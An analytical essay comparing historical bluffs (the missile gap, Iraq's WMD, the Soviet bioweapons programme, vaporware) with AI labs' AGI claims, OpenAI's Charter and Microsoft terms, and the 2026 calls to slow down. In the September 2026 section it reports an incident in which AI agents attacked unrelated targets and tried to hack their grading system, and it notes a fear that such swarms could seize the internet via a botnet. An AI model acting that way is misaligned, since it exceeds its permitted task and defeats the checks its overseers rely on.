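Meanwhile, the United States started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once after the Soviet successes of 1957. By 1967 it had 1,000 Minuteman missile launchers on land and 656 Polaris missile launchers on submarines, according to Robert McNamara, then Secretary of Defense. In *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara (1967) said that American security depended on preparing for a "worst plausible case". A planner who follows this rule will respond to a boast that might be true, even without believing it.

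It is hard to say how much of the American build-up was due to Khrushchev's bluff. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) traces the scare to the surge in Soviet missile development and space flight that began in 1957, which would have alarmed Americans even if he had said nothing. McNamara's figures also date from six years after American intelligence agencies stopped believing in the gap.

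To disprove the missile gap, the agencies had to show that missiles were absent from a vast country. U-2 spy planes photographed the main test sites, but not most of the possible deployment sites. President Eisenhower halted the flights for sixteen months during the controversy, and they ended for good after the Soviets shot one down in May 1960. Missile tests provided other evidence. A panel of experts had expected 30 to 40 Soviet ICBM tests by July 1959, but counted only 25 when it met in late August. It concluded that the programme was moving at a "deliberate" pace, though the agencies still forecast far too many missiles.

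In August 1960, the first successful Corona satellite mission returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. The following spring Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, called the missile gap a hoax. In September 1961, US intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 launchers in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), a secret document since published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. They had good coverage of only a little over half of the most likely deployment areas, and the Air Force still believed there were about 50 launchers. The new estimate exposed Khrushchev's bluff as a crisis over Berlin was nearing its peak.

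Even well-informed people could still believe in the missile gap until the photographs arrived. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960 and received a CIA briefing on Soviet missiles that July. Day argues in *Of myths and missiles* that Kennedy could still legitimately take the Air Force's side after the briefing, because nobody had yet looked at large parts of Siberia.

An AI lab could similarly bluff by using a real achievement to make a false claim credible. Sputnik proved that the Soviet Union could build a powerful rocket, and listeners inferred that it could build hundreds. If a rival had pledged to stop competing with any lab that got close to AGI, a lab could publish one impressive result and let the rival infer that the rest of its research was equally advanced. This bluff would be harder to detect than the Soviet one, because satellites can photograph missile launch sites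 but not the capabilities of an unreleased AI model.

### Iraq's uncertain weapons

Iraq under Saddam Hussein may have wanted to look armed to some countries and disarmed to others, whereas the Soviet Union had wanted to look strong to everyone. Iraq told the United Nations that it had destroyed its weapons of mass destruction (WMD). At the same time, according to the Christian Science Monitor opinion column *No WMD, but Hussein's threat clear*, Saddam used a series of deceptions to keep the United States, Israel, Iran and even his own generals guessing.

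Iraq's official statement was closer to the truth than most Western governments thought. After the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, the Iraq Survey Group spent sixteen months looking for weapons. It concluded that Iraq had essentially lost its WMD capability in 1991, although Saddam wanted to rebuild it once international sanctions ended.

The group's findings are usually called the Duelfer report, after Charles Duelfer, who led its final stage. According to the chapter *Regime Strategic Intent*, Saddam valued these weapons because he believed that chemical weapons had halted Iranian offensives in the war of 1980 to 1988, and that his WMD had deterred American-led forces from advancing further after they freed Kuwait in 1991. If so, openly admitting that he had none left might have seemed dangerous. In a news report reproduced in Prairie Pundit's *Saddam's deterrence backfired*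 (2005), Duelfer said that Saddam knew of reports about Iran's own weapons and "created a certain ambiguity about what his capabilities were". RFE/RL reported that the main aim was to deter Iran, not to threaten the United States, and that many senior Iraqi officers were unsure until late 2002 whether their country had such weapons.

A later study of the regime suggests that Saddam himself had doubts. According to the Middle East Forum's summary, *About Those Iraqi WMD*, people feared for their lives if they disappointed him, so scientists "always reported the next wonder weapon was right around the corner". Saddam wanted other countries to think he had WMD because weakness might invite an attack. He eventually realised he needed to convince Western governments that he had none, but failed to do so before the invasion.

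An article in War on the Rocks, published around the war's twentieth anniversary, disputes this account. Citing the millions of pages of internal records that became available after Saddam's fall, it argues that he did not use ambiguity to deter Iran. The Duelfer report drew partly on interviews with former officials and found no written plan for reviving the weapons, only Saddam's occasional remarks to his lieutenants. Iraq may also have been secretive for the simpler reason that Saddam resented having inspectors in his most secure places. Duelfer thought American officials might have underestimated how much this offended him.

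If Duelfer is right about Iran, Saddam's behaviour resembles that in Baliga and Sjöström's model, where uncertainty about whether a state has weapons can substitute for having them. But if War on the Rocks is right, Saddam was not bluffing. Iraq had a history of deception and failed to prove that it had disarmed, and foreign governments mistook that failure for a bluff.

An AI lab could face the same conflict between audiences, and staff who were afraid to report failure might also have misinformed its leaders. But Iraq had once possessed and used chemical weapons, so the question was whether it still had them. With AGI, outsiders have to judge whether a lab has achieved something for the first time, without old stocks or production records to check against.

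### A secret programme under a treaty

Concealment is harder to study than boasting because it leaves no public claim to check. The largest documented case is the Soviet biological weapons programme, which grew after the Soviet Union promised not to have one.

The United States renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. Britain had proposed a treaty banning them everywhere, with inspections and a ban on research. American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions, as the historian Milton Leitenberg recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, his 2014 testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives. The resulting Biological Weapons Convention, signed in April 1972 and in force from March 1975, banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but gave nobody the right to inspect a suspicious laboratory.

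In 1973 the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, an agency that ran much of its secret biological weapons work. At its peak the wider programme employed between 25,000 and 32,000 people, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Biological Weapons*. Ken Alibek, who was deputy director of Biopreparat before he defected, describes in *Biohazard* a network of more than forty sites that involved the ministries of agriculture and health as well as defence.

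Much of this work was easy to pass off as legitimate. About half of Biopreparat's staff worked on new weapons and the other half on cures and antidotes. Research on a dangerous microbe may serve either purpose, and the treaty didn't ban research.

The first serious evidence of the Soviet biological weapons program was an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979. According to the Jamestown Foundation, President Boris Yeltsin admitted years later that an accident at a military laboratory had caused it. Much better evidence came in October 1989, sixteen years after Biopreparat's founding, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its four major research institutes, defected to Britain.

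History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* reports, from Soviet documents, that officials decided to keep up their cover story after the United States and Britain protested about the weapons program. Alibek's defection in 1992 brought more evidence of the program. Yeltsin ordered an end to offensive research that April, but *Soviet biological weapons program* quotes a 2012 history as saying that his decree was not obeyed.

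It is still unclear why Soviet leaders wanted biological weapons. A 900-page history of the programme could not establish its purpose or intended targets, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Most of the available information comes from people who worked in the civilian part of the programme, where even managers lacked the clearance to know how top-level decisions were made.

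A mutual pause among AI labs would most resemble this case in its mixture of permitted and forbidden work. If labs agreed to stop increasing their models' capabilities but to continue safety research, one of them could hide capability work within its safety team, since many experiments could serve both purposes. Labs have less control over their staff than the Soviet Union, which could imprison people who talked and prevent most people from leaving the country. AI researchers often move between competing companies, so a lab might struggle to keep a programme of 25,000 people secret for sixteen years. But it could need far fewer people, especially if AI systems did most of the research.

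### Software that arrived late or never

Software companies are the closest comparison to AI labs, since they compete for customers, investors and staff in the same industry. For decades some have announced products long before they were ready, and some of this "vaporware", as the industry calls it, never appeared.

In a 2001 study, Bayus, Jain and Rao examined 123 important software products that companies had announced in advance between 1985 and 1995. Of these, 47% arrived more than three months late. They argued that some firms deliberately use such announcements to discourage competitors from developing similar products. A smaller company may give up if it thinks a dominant one is about to release the same thing.

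The 47% figure measures only lateness, however, and the share of firms that deliberately misled rivals is unknown. In a 1995 survey of 8,000 American software projects, only 16% finished on time, within budget and with all their planned features, and companies cancelled more than 30% before completion. Because so many projects fail honestly, a missed date is weak evidence of a bluff. A study of delays also leaves out the most extreme vaporware, the products that never arrived, because no one can measure how late a product is until it appears.

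Later work has tried to explain when a false announcement would benefit a company. *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* models an established company and a possible competitor, each with its own private view of whether a new product will sell. The established company may lie about its plans to keep the competitor out. This tactic would eventually stop working if the company became known for false announcements, and *Vaporware* (Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm, 2010) includes this effect in its model. Announcements in that model are cheap talk, but they can still convey some information about a product's quality because lying can damage a company's reputation.

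Investors seem to make a similar distinction. Prasad Mishra and Bhabra (2001), in *Assessing the economic worth of new product pre‐announcement signals*, found that share prices rose after announcements that contained evidence and would be hard to reverse, and that investors ignored announcements without such evidence. A 1997 study by Hendricks and Singhal found that companies lost an average of 5.25% of their market value, or about $119 million, when they announced a delay. Mukherjee, in *Product Introduction Strategies in the Age of Social Media*, argues that scrutiny by consumers and the media has made vaporware even more damaging to the companies that announce it.

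These investors were more sceptical than the students who trusted exaggerated messages in Cai and Wang's experiment, perhaps partly because the investors could sell their shares or wait, and many were professionals who saw hundreds of announcements. A lab that stepped aside under a stop-and-assist clause could not reverse its decision as easily.

As with these software companies, outsiders may be unable to tell an AI lab's sincere forecast from a bluff until the date has passed. Customers can see whether a promised program has gone on sale, so a false announcement misleads them only for a limited time. A lab that misses its date for AGI, however, can argue about the definition or say that the system exists but is too dangerous to release.

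### Whether rivals held back or sped up

The missile gap is the clearest case of exaggeration backfiring. Khrushchev's boasts about Soviet missiles won him no treaty and helped persuade the United States, a richer rival, to build more missiles. This fits the prediction from race models that a lab that seems ahead but within reach will make its rivals work faster.

Germany's bluffs about its rearmament had more mixed results. Mihalka (1982), in *Soviet Strategic Deception, 1955-1981*, argues that Hitler deterred other countries from intervening in the mid-to-late 1930s by exaggerating his forces. But inflated figures in the British press also put pressure on Britain to rearm. When German officials noticed this, they began a new deception, suggesting that Germany was rearming only fast enough to match Britain's current programme.

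The same exaggeration seems to have given other countries a reason not to confront Germany immediately, because they expected a war to do them more harm, but also a reason to build weapons faster. An AI lab that overstated its progress might similarly discourage a rival from attacking or suing it, yet encourage that rival to buy more computing power.

The effect of Iraq's ambiguity about its weapons is harder to judge. Iran did not invade Iraq between 1991 and 2003, but it might not have invaded anyway. Hans Blix, the former chief United Nations weapons inspector, thought Iraq had kept up the appearance of having weapons to deter a military attack. If so, the bluff failed against the United States, which invaded partly because its government believed the weapons existed.

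The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme, and the United States didn't rebuild the stocks it had destroyed, so the Soviet Union kept its advantage without starting a visible race. But American restraint didn't depend on Soviet restraint, because President Nixon had renounced the weapons more than two years before the Biological Weapons Convention. A lab that had promised to pause only if its rivals did might resume work as soon as it suspected cheating.

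None of the governments in these cases gave up a major programme because a rival claimed to be ahead. That is weak evidence about a stop-and-assist clause, since none had promised to do so and all were dealing with enemies. OpenAI's clause applied only to a project whose values OpenAI approved of, and it might fear such a project's success much less than the United States feared Khrushchev's. A lab that thought its competitor was reckless would be in a position more like the American one, with both a reason to race and an excuse for not applying the pledge.

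### The bluffs that nobody exposed

Historians can study only the bluffs they know about. Mihalka points out that plans for deception should have limited circulation and so rarely become public. The three government bluffs came to light through unusual events: the invention of spy satellites, the invasion of Iraq, and defections from the collapsing Soviet state. A private company's bluff might stay hidden if the company cancels the project and an agreement stops former staff from talking.

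The missing cases could also make overstating seem to backfire more often than it does. A rival that feels threatened has a strong reason to find out the truth, as the United States did with its satellites. A rival that has given up has less reason to keep checking. Suppose 10 exaggerated claims made rivals speed up and 10 made them stop. If investigators exposed five of the first group and one of the second, historians who knew only of those six would conclude that exaggeration usually backfires, even though it worked half the time.

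Sometimes even the people running a deception can't tell whether it has worked. Mihalka quotes Ladislav Bittman, a former head of Czechoslovakia's disinformation section, on a campaign that began in 1963 to mislead NATO about the strength of the Czechoslovak army. The campaign used false media reports, hundreds of double agents and dummy missile ramps. NATO never visibly reacted, and the section's only sign of success was that the Russians insisted the campaign continue.

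Conversely, some famous bluffs may not have been bluffs. At an air display in Moscow in July 1955, American observers counted 28 new Soviet long-range bombers, and Air Force intelligence assumed that about twice as many existed. Mihalka gives a count of 29 and says that later estimates put the number of operational bombers at only ten, which would make the display a deliberate trick. Some intelligence analysts later suggested that the same planes had flown past twice, but Kaplan writes that nobody has confirmed this. CIA analysts had other evidence suggesting that the display was a fluke or that the Soviet Union had flown every bomber it had. If it had flown them all, the exaggeration came from Air Force intelligence, which doubled the count.

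## OpenAI's promises tied to AGI, 2018 to 2026

In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a rival that got ahead of it in developing AGI. From 2019, it also had a contract that would take away some of Microsoft's rights if OpenAI itself reached AGI. OpenAI published new principles without the Charter promise on 26 April 2026, and announced the end of the contract's AGI terms the next day.

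### The demand at the top of Amodei's list

OpenAI wrote the Charter after refining its strategy for two years, with comments from people inside and outside the organisation. At the time it was recruiting researchers by appealing to their ideals. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker in April 2026 (quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*) that Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told early recruits it would remain a pure nonprofit, and that programmers took significant pay cuts to join. The clause promising to put safety ahead of winning would have suited that appeal, so it could be useful to OpenAI years before anyone was close to AGI.

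Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, worked at OpenAI when it was negotiating Microsoft's first investment. According to Farrow and Marantz, he gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands, and the first was to preserve what he called the merge-and-assist clause. Altman agreed. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block any OpenAI merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. Altman denied that the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud and got a colleague to confirm it. Altman says he doesn't remember this.

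Amodei now leads one of OpenAI's chief rivals, so his account of the quarrel calls for some caution. Whoever is right about the conversation, the provision matters because it let Microsoft block a merger, the most complete form of help OpenAI could offer. OpenAI could still have stopped competing and lent a rival its staff, since the Charter doesn't mention mergers. But by 2025 Microsoft also had exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, so OpenAI might have needed its consent to hand that technology to a competitor. A rival hoping for such help would have had to convince Microsoft, which stood to lose from it as an investor in OpenAI.

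### Whether a rival ever met the condition

OpenAI is not known to have invoked the clause or negotiated any of the case-by-case agreements that the Charter mentions. According to an argument published in March 2026, OpenAI should already have invoked it. The argument was that the promise applied because OpenAI's own leaders were forecasting AGI within the Charter's two-year window and rankings of AI models put competitors ahead of OpenAI.

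In June 2025, Altman wrote on his blog, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Farrow and Marantz similarly suggested that, if this was true, OpenAI had arguably reached the point at which the Charter might require it to join forces with a competitor.

A ranking shows which released model does best on certain tasks, not how close its developer is to AGI. The top-ranked lab could still be ten years away, and a lab in third place could have a much stronger unreleased model. The forecasts don't settle which lab is close either. If OpenAI's leaders put the chance that somebody builds AGI within two years at 60%, that figure could come from three labs with independent chances of about 26% each, all well below even. If the leaders instead gave OpenAI a 60% chance and a rival 62%, both would pass the Charter's suggested test, so it would be hard to say that the rival had come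 close "before we do".

The rival must also be "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious", terms OpenAI never defined. On a podcast in July 2026, Altman called some of the visions presented by other companies "quite terrifying" and promised to push against them, but didn't name the companies, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). If he thinks this about his competitors, he is unlikely to decide that one deserves his help, however far ahead it is. Anthropic would be an obvious candidate, since the man who fought hardest for the clause founded it with other former OpenAI staff, but OpenAI alone would judge whether Anthropic's values qualified.

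The March argument does show that OpenAI owed people an explanation. Its leaders kept forecasting AGI in public, and the suggested trigger was also a forecast, so they could have said why they thought the clause did not yet apply. Outsiders could not tell whether they believed that no rival was ahead, believed that none was careful enough, or no longer intended to keep the promise. No rival is known to have exaggerated its progress to claim OpenAI's help, which is what one would expect if nobody thought the help would come.

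### New principles and an old web page

Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, listed five: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The post doesn't mention the Charter and contains no promise to stop competing with anyone. The closest thing to such a promise is a sentence about future periods in which OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" until they have sufficiently solved serious safety problems. Such a period would begin because of an unsolved problem, regardless of who was ahead. A rival would gain little by overstating its progress, because this wording no longer offers the leading project anything.

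A press comparison on index.vn counts 12 mentions of AGI in the 2018 document and two in the new one. It also finds the new commitments vaguer, with fewer promises about OpenAI's own conduct and more suggestions for governments and the industry. Altman promised to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but the post doesn't explain why the stop-and-assist promise is missing. The Decoder notes that OpenAI explicitly reserves the right to change course in its adaptability principle.

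In August 2026 the Charter was still online, with the promise in the present tense and no notice of withdrawal. Its introduction still said that the Charter would guide OpenAI throughout the development of AGI. But in its *Public policy agenda* of June 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that "five core principles" guide its work, and listed the new ones. OpenAI's *Our structure*, which explains who controls the company, doesn't mention the Charter either.

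OpenAI has probably superseded the clause without formally withdrawing it. The clause is still online, so critics can quote it, but OpenAI can answer that other principles now guide its work. A lab deciding whether to reveal its progress in exchange for OpenAI's help would be unwise to rely on the clause.

Another of OpenAI's safety promises lapsed in a similar way. In 2023 the company pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new "superalignment" team, which was to work on keeping very advanced AI under control. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told Farrow and Marantz that it received between 1% and 2%. The researchers believed that OpenAI kept the better hardware for profitable work, which OpenAI disputes. The company dissolved the team in 2024. Staff could compare the computing power they received with the promised 20%, but the Charter gives them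 no similar measure.

### What Microsoft would lose

The AGI terms in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft received much closer attention because Microsoft had money at stake. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, on terms that let it profit from technology OpenAI built before AGI but not from AGI itself. In the announcement, OpenAI (2019) wrote that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology".

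OpenAI's website later stated that its nonprofit's board would determine when it had attained AGI, and that AGI was excluded from Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms. CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft should it be attained* quotes the passage. OpenAI would therefore decide whether it had attained AGI while standing to gain from one of the answers.

OpenAI also described AGI inconsistently. The Charter defines it as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The 2019 announcement described a system that would master fields at the level of a world expert, and more fields than any one human could. A system might meet the Charter's definition years before it met the harder 2019 one.

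*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) recounts how the companies later added a financial test. In December 2024, The Information reported that under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. Futurism, citing The Wall Street Journal, links a similar test to "sufficient AGI", a category OpenAI could declare instead. Both accounts refer to the ability to generate profits, not profits already earned, so OpenAI could have argued that a new model would eventually make enough money, and Microsoft could have disputed that.

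In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms requiring an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft's rights to models and products would now last until 2032 and cover models built after AGI, so a declaration could no longer end its access to the technology it was selling. A verified declaration would still end OpenAI's revenue-share payments and Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods, though the research rights would expire in 2030 in any case.

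| Period | What AGI would change | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 announcement | Microsoft's role as preferred partner covered only "pre-AGI" technology | Not stated |
| OpenAI's former structure page | Microsoft's licences and commercial terms would not cover AGI | The board of OpenAI's nonprofit |
| October 2025 to April 2026 | Microsoft would lose its exclusivity, its revenue share and its research rights, but keep models and products until 2032 | OpenAI would declare AGI and a panel would verify it |
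| From 27 April 2026 | Nothing in the published terms | Nobody |

OpenAI and Microsoft did not publish a definition of AGI, the panel's criteria or its members' names, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin*. Under the published terms, the panel could check only a declaration that OpenAI chose to make. This protected Microsoft against a premature claim, but the terms included no procedure for finding out whether OpenAI had reached AGI without declaring it.

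OpenAI and Microsoft (2026) confirmed in a joint statement on 27 February that the definition and the process were unchanged. An amendment that OpenAI announced on 27 April removed both. Under the amendment, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent analyst of the company, and Willison both read this as the end of the AGI clause. Brockman confirmed to reporters that September that the contract no longer had a trigger tied to AGI.

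### Why the two companies wanted different answers

In late 2025, Microsoft's stake of about 27% in OpenAI reduced, but did not remove, the conflict between their financial interests over declaring AGI. If a verified declaration had saved OpenAI $10 billion in future payments to Microsoft, and OpenAI's value had risen by the same amount, Microsoft's shares would have gained about $2.7 billion. Microsoft would still have been about $7.3 billion worse off overall, and OpenAI's other owners about $7.3 billion better off.

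The $10 billion figure is invented, but sums of that size were plausible. According to Quartz (2026), a Microsoft executive testified in 2026 that the company had collected about $9.5 billion in revenue through its relationship with OpenAI, in which it had invested more than $13 billion.

Executives on each side held beliefs about AGI that matched their companies' interests. During the negotiations in 2025, Altman and other OpenAI executives thought they were close to being able to declare AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could reach such a benchmark, according to a report excerpted by OODA Loop. According to Futurism, people at OpenAI had discussed declaring AGI on the basis of a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. Some at Microsoft considered the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable" but had accepted it in 2019 because Microsoft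 was so far behind in AI. TMCnet's *OpenAI–Microsoft Rift Centers on AGI Trigger Clause* reports that an internal OpenAI paper sorting AI into five levels also caused friction, though that account is thin.

Beliefs can line up with interests like this without anyone lying. Altman works with unreleased models every day and may have been more impressed by them than Nadella was. People also find it easier to believe things that would make them richer. Still, a third company using this dispute to judge how close OpenAI was to AGI should have discounted both sides' claims.

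OpenAI could also benefit from talk of declaring AGI without actually declaring it. OpenAI wanted Microsoft's support for turning its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, and Microsoft wanted to be rid of the clause. In October 2025 OpenAI got the support and Microsoft got rights to models built after AGI. That looks like a trade, although the companies haven't said which concession was given in exchange for which.

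Declaring AGI also had disadvantages for OpenAI. The October terms limited the computing power Microsoft could use for any model it built with OpenAI's technology in pursuit of AGI, but only until OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI. A declaration could therefore have made Microsoft a stronger competitor. OpenAI would also have had to defend its claim before the panel, and a public rejection might have embarrassed it in front of investors.

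### What OpenAI's leaders said about AGI

The most suspicious early claim was about China's progress. Farrow and Marantz report that in the summer of 2017, Altman warned US intelligence officials about a Chinese "A.G.I. Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions in public money to keep up. When the officials asked for evidence, he answered, "I've heard things." He later promised one of them evidence and never sent it. Altman says he doesn't recall describing China's efforts in exactly this way. Mowshowitz calls the claim false. If it was, a lab exaggerated a rival's progress to win government help a year before the Charter.

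Altman's later statements about OpenAI's progress were mixed. At a conference in December 2024, he suggested that not much might change in the first couple of years after AGI. The Verge thought this made OpenAI's definition less grand than before, and noted that the Microsoft deal contained "what amounts to an escape hatch". An easier definition would have let OpenAI use that exit sooner. But the following month, Altman tried to quash rumours that OpenAI had secretly achieved AGI, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl*. If he had been preparing to declare AGI, he might have let the rumours spread.

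Weeks later, in his essay *Three Observations*, Altman wrote that systems that "start to point to AGI" were coming into view. In a footnote to the word AGI, he said he did not intend "to alter or interpret the definitions and processes" in OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft. He called the footnote silly and blamed journalists who might otherwise write something silly. The footnote shows he knew Microsoft could treat his public forecast as a legal claim, and that he wanted it read only as a forecast.

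By December 2025 Altman was saying that AGI might already have "whooshed by", according to Windows Central. In July 2026, after the contract's AGI terms had ended, he said, "We're now, like, in the singularity." When GPT-6 Astra launched that September, Brockman said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). When reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Siegler thinks AGI had become a marketing term.

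OpenAI's leaders made their boldest claims after Microsoft's terms had ended, which suggests that escaping those terms was not the main reason for such talk. The contract may even have restrained them, since a careless sentence could have started a legal dispute. The end of the terms removed one reason to overstate progress, but it also made the claims less informative. A formal declaration in 2025 would have risked a lawsuit and, from October, gone before a panel. Brockman's remark risked no lawsuit and needed no panel review, so anyone at OpenAI could have made it whether or not they believed it.

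### Other explanations for the same statements

OpenAI was raising money through most of this period, which gave its leaders a reason to sound optimistic about AGI, with or without a clause about Microsoft. An investor who thinks AGI is near will pay more for a share of the company. In February 2026, on the same day it confirmed that the AGI terms were unchanged, OpenAI announced new partners and new funding, including a planned $50 billion investment from Amazon.

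Altman and Brockman may also have changed their minds because the technology improved. OpenAI used earlier models to supervise much of Astra's training, which it had not done for any previous release. Astra was also its first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. That August, the Japanese news site Ledge.ai (2026) reported in a headline that Altman already rated Astra as capable as an AI research intern and expected an internal system worthy of the name AGI by the end of the year. An honest executive who saw these results would have sounded more confident in September 2026 than in January 2025.

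Regulation could lead a lab to overstate or understate its progress, because sounding close to AGI may invite restrictions or may persuade a government that the lab is too important to hold back. Mowshowitz thinks Altman stressed the dangers of AI when that was useful to him and plays them down now that it isn't. The New Yorker's article, as he summarises it, also describes OpenAI lobbying quietly against bills that resembled what Altman had asked for in public. Regulatory incentives would explain a change of tone about risk better than they explain the claims about AGI, which grew bolder even as concern about the technology rose.

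Several events could explain the two changes of April 2026, when OpenAI published its new principles on the 26th and the Microsoft amendment on the 27th. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, was suing the company. On 28 April he testified about an early understanding that the for-profit arm would cease to exist once OpenAI had "figured out" AGI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI's lawyers might well have wanted fewer obligations that depended on AGI. But Microsoft had also hinted at disputing OpenAI's deal with Amazon, and the amendment let OpenAI sell all its products through any cloud provider, so the two companies had a commercial reason to renegotiate that month. The Decoder connects the principles with criticism of OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon.

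With so many funding rounds, launches, negotiations and court dates, almost anything OpenAI's leaders said would have come shortly before or after an event that gave them a motive. Suppose an observer starts with a 0.3 probability that a given claim about AGI is a bluff. Suppose also that 90% of bluffs fall within a month of some event from which the company could profit, and that 75% of honest claims do too, because such events are so common. Learning that a claim was well timed then raises the probability of a bluff to

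(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.75) ≈ 0.34.

The timing would be much better evidence if OpenAI rarely had anything to gain. If only 10% of honest claims fell so close to a profitable event, the same timing would raise the probability to about 0.79. But OpenAI is nearly always selling or negotiating something, so an internal forecast that contradicted a public one from the same month would be far stronger evidence than the date of a speech.

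## Suspicion of bluffing in the 2026 calls to slow down

In September 2026 the heads of several AI labs began calling for slower AI progress, including at their own labs. These calls rest partly on claims about what the labs' unreleased systems can do, though they seem less self-serving than boasts about AGI. A rival that believes the claims may give up time it could have spent catching up. The labs' statements and actions since then give outsiders some evidence of whether the warnings were sincere or tactical.

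### What Amodei proposed in September

On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed by what he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

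Amodei used "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators should confirm that they had done so. He did not ask anyone to stop training models. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan had three steps. Anthropic committed to the first, admitting embedded evaluators, whether or not other companies did the same. The evaluators would work alongside the company's staff, as some bank supervisors do, to check whether it kept its safety commitments and to report incidents. In the second step, AI companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warned that some of this would be legally difficult without government support. In the third step, democratic governments would try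 to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic's only unilateral promise that day was therefore to let outsiders observe its work, which it could have done without slowing down.

### What the other labs agreed to

Sam Altman answered on X, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", according to Brewster (2026), in *'Dario is right'*. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, counted endorsements of a slower pace from the four biggest labs within nine hours. Earlier in the year, Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's chief executive had both suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

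Altman's and Musk's statements contain no date, speed limit or condition. Rivals could learn little from them, because a lab that intended to keep racing could have posted the same words and hoped that the others meant them. Rivals might have learned more from a refusal, since a lab that refused would have looked reckless to regulators and recruits. By 16 September the apparent agreement was already under strain, and ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported disagreement over a coordinated slowdown.

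On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page document asks companies for four layers of checks, including outside assessment and independent board-level oversight. The document refers only vaguely to future laws. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) also describes a voluntary agreement on controls, audits and boards.

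None of these measures limits how fast a company can train new models. A company could pass every audit while training as fast as its chips allowed, so signing the accord was little evidence of its willingness to slow down. Amodei called the accord only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu interpreted as a claim that the job was done.

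OpenAI's behaviour that day was hard to interpret. Altman said the company would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", but it was reportedly also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, so it may have given up less than it seemed to. It also launched a range of products designed to make AI more persistent and independent.

### What Anthropic did in November

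Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, was more specific about law. He proposed compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators at every frontier company, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and power to block models whose safety had not kept up with their capabilities. Under the speed limit, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its future models, and a qualified government agency could lengthen the wait.

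Anthropic also took some steps alone. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company would try a 14-day version of the waiting period after training each model that "advances the frontier". It had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment.

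| Statement or step | Type | Does it slow work on capabilities? |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Unconditional | No |
| Limits on pace agreed between companies in democracies | Conditional on rivals, with government support | Yes, if they agree |
| Limits agreed with authoritarian states | Conditional on other governments | Yes, if they agree |
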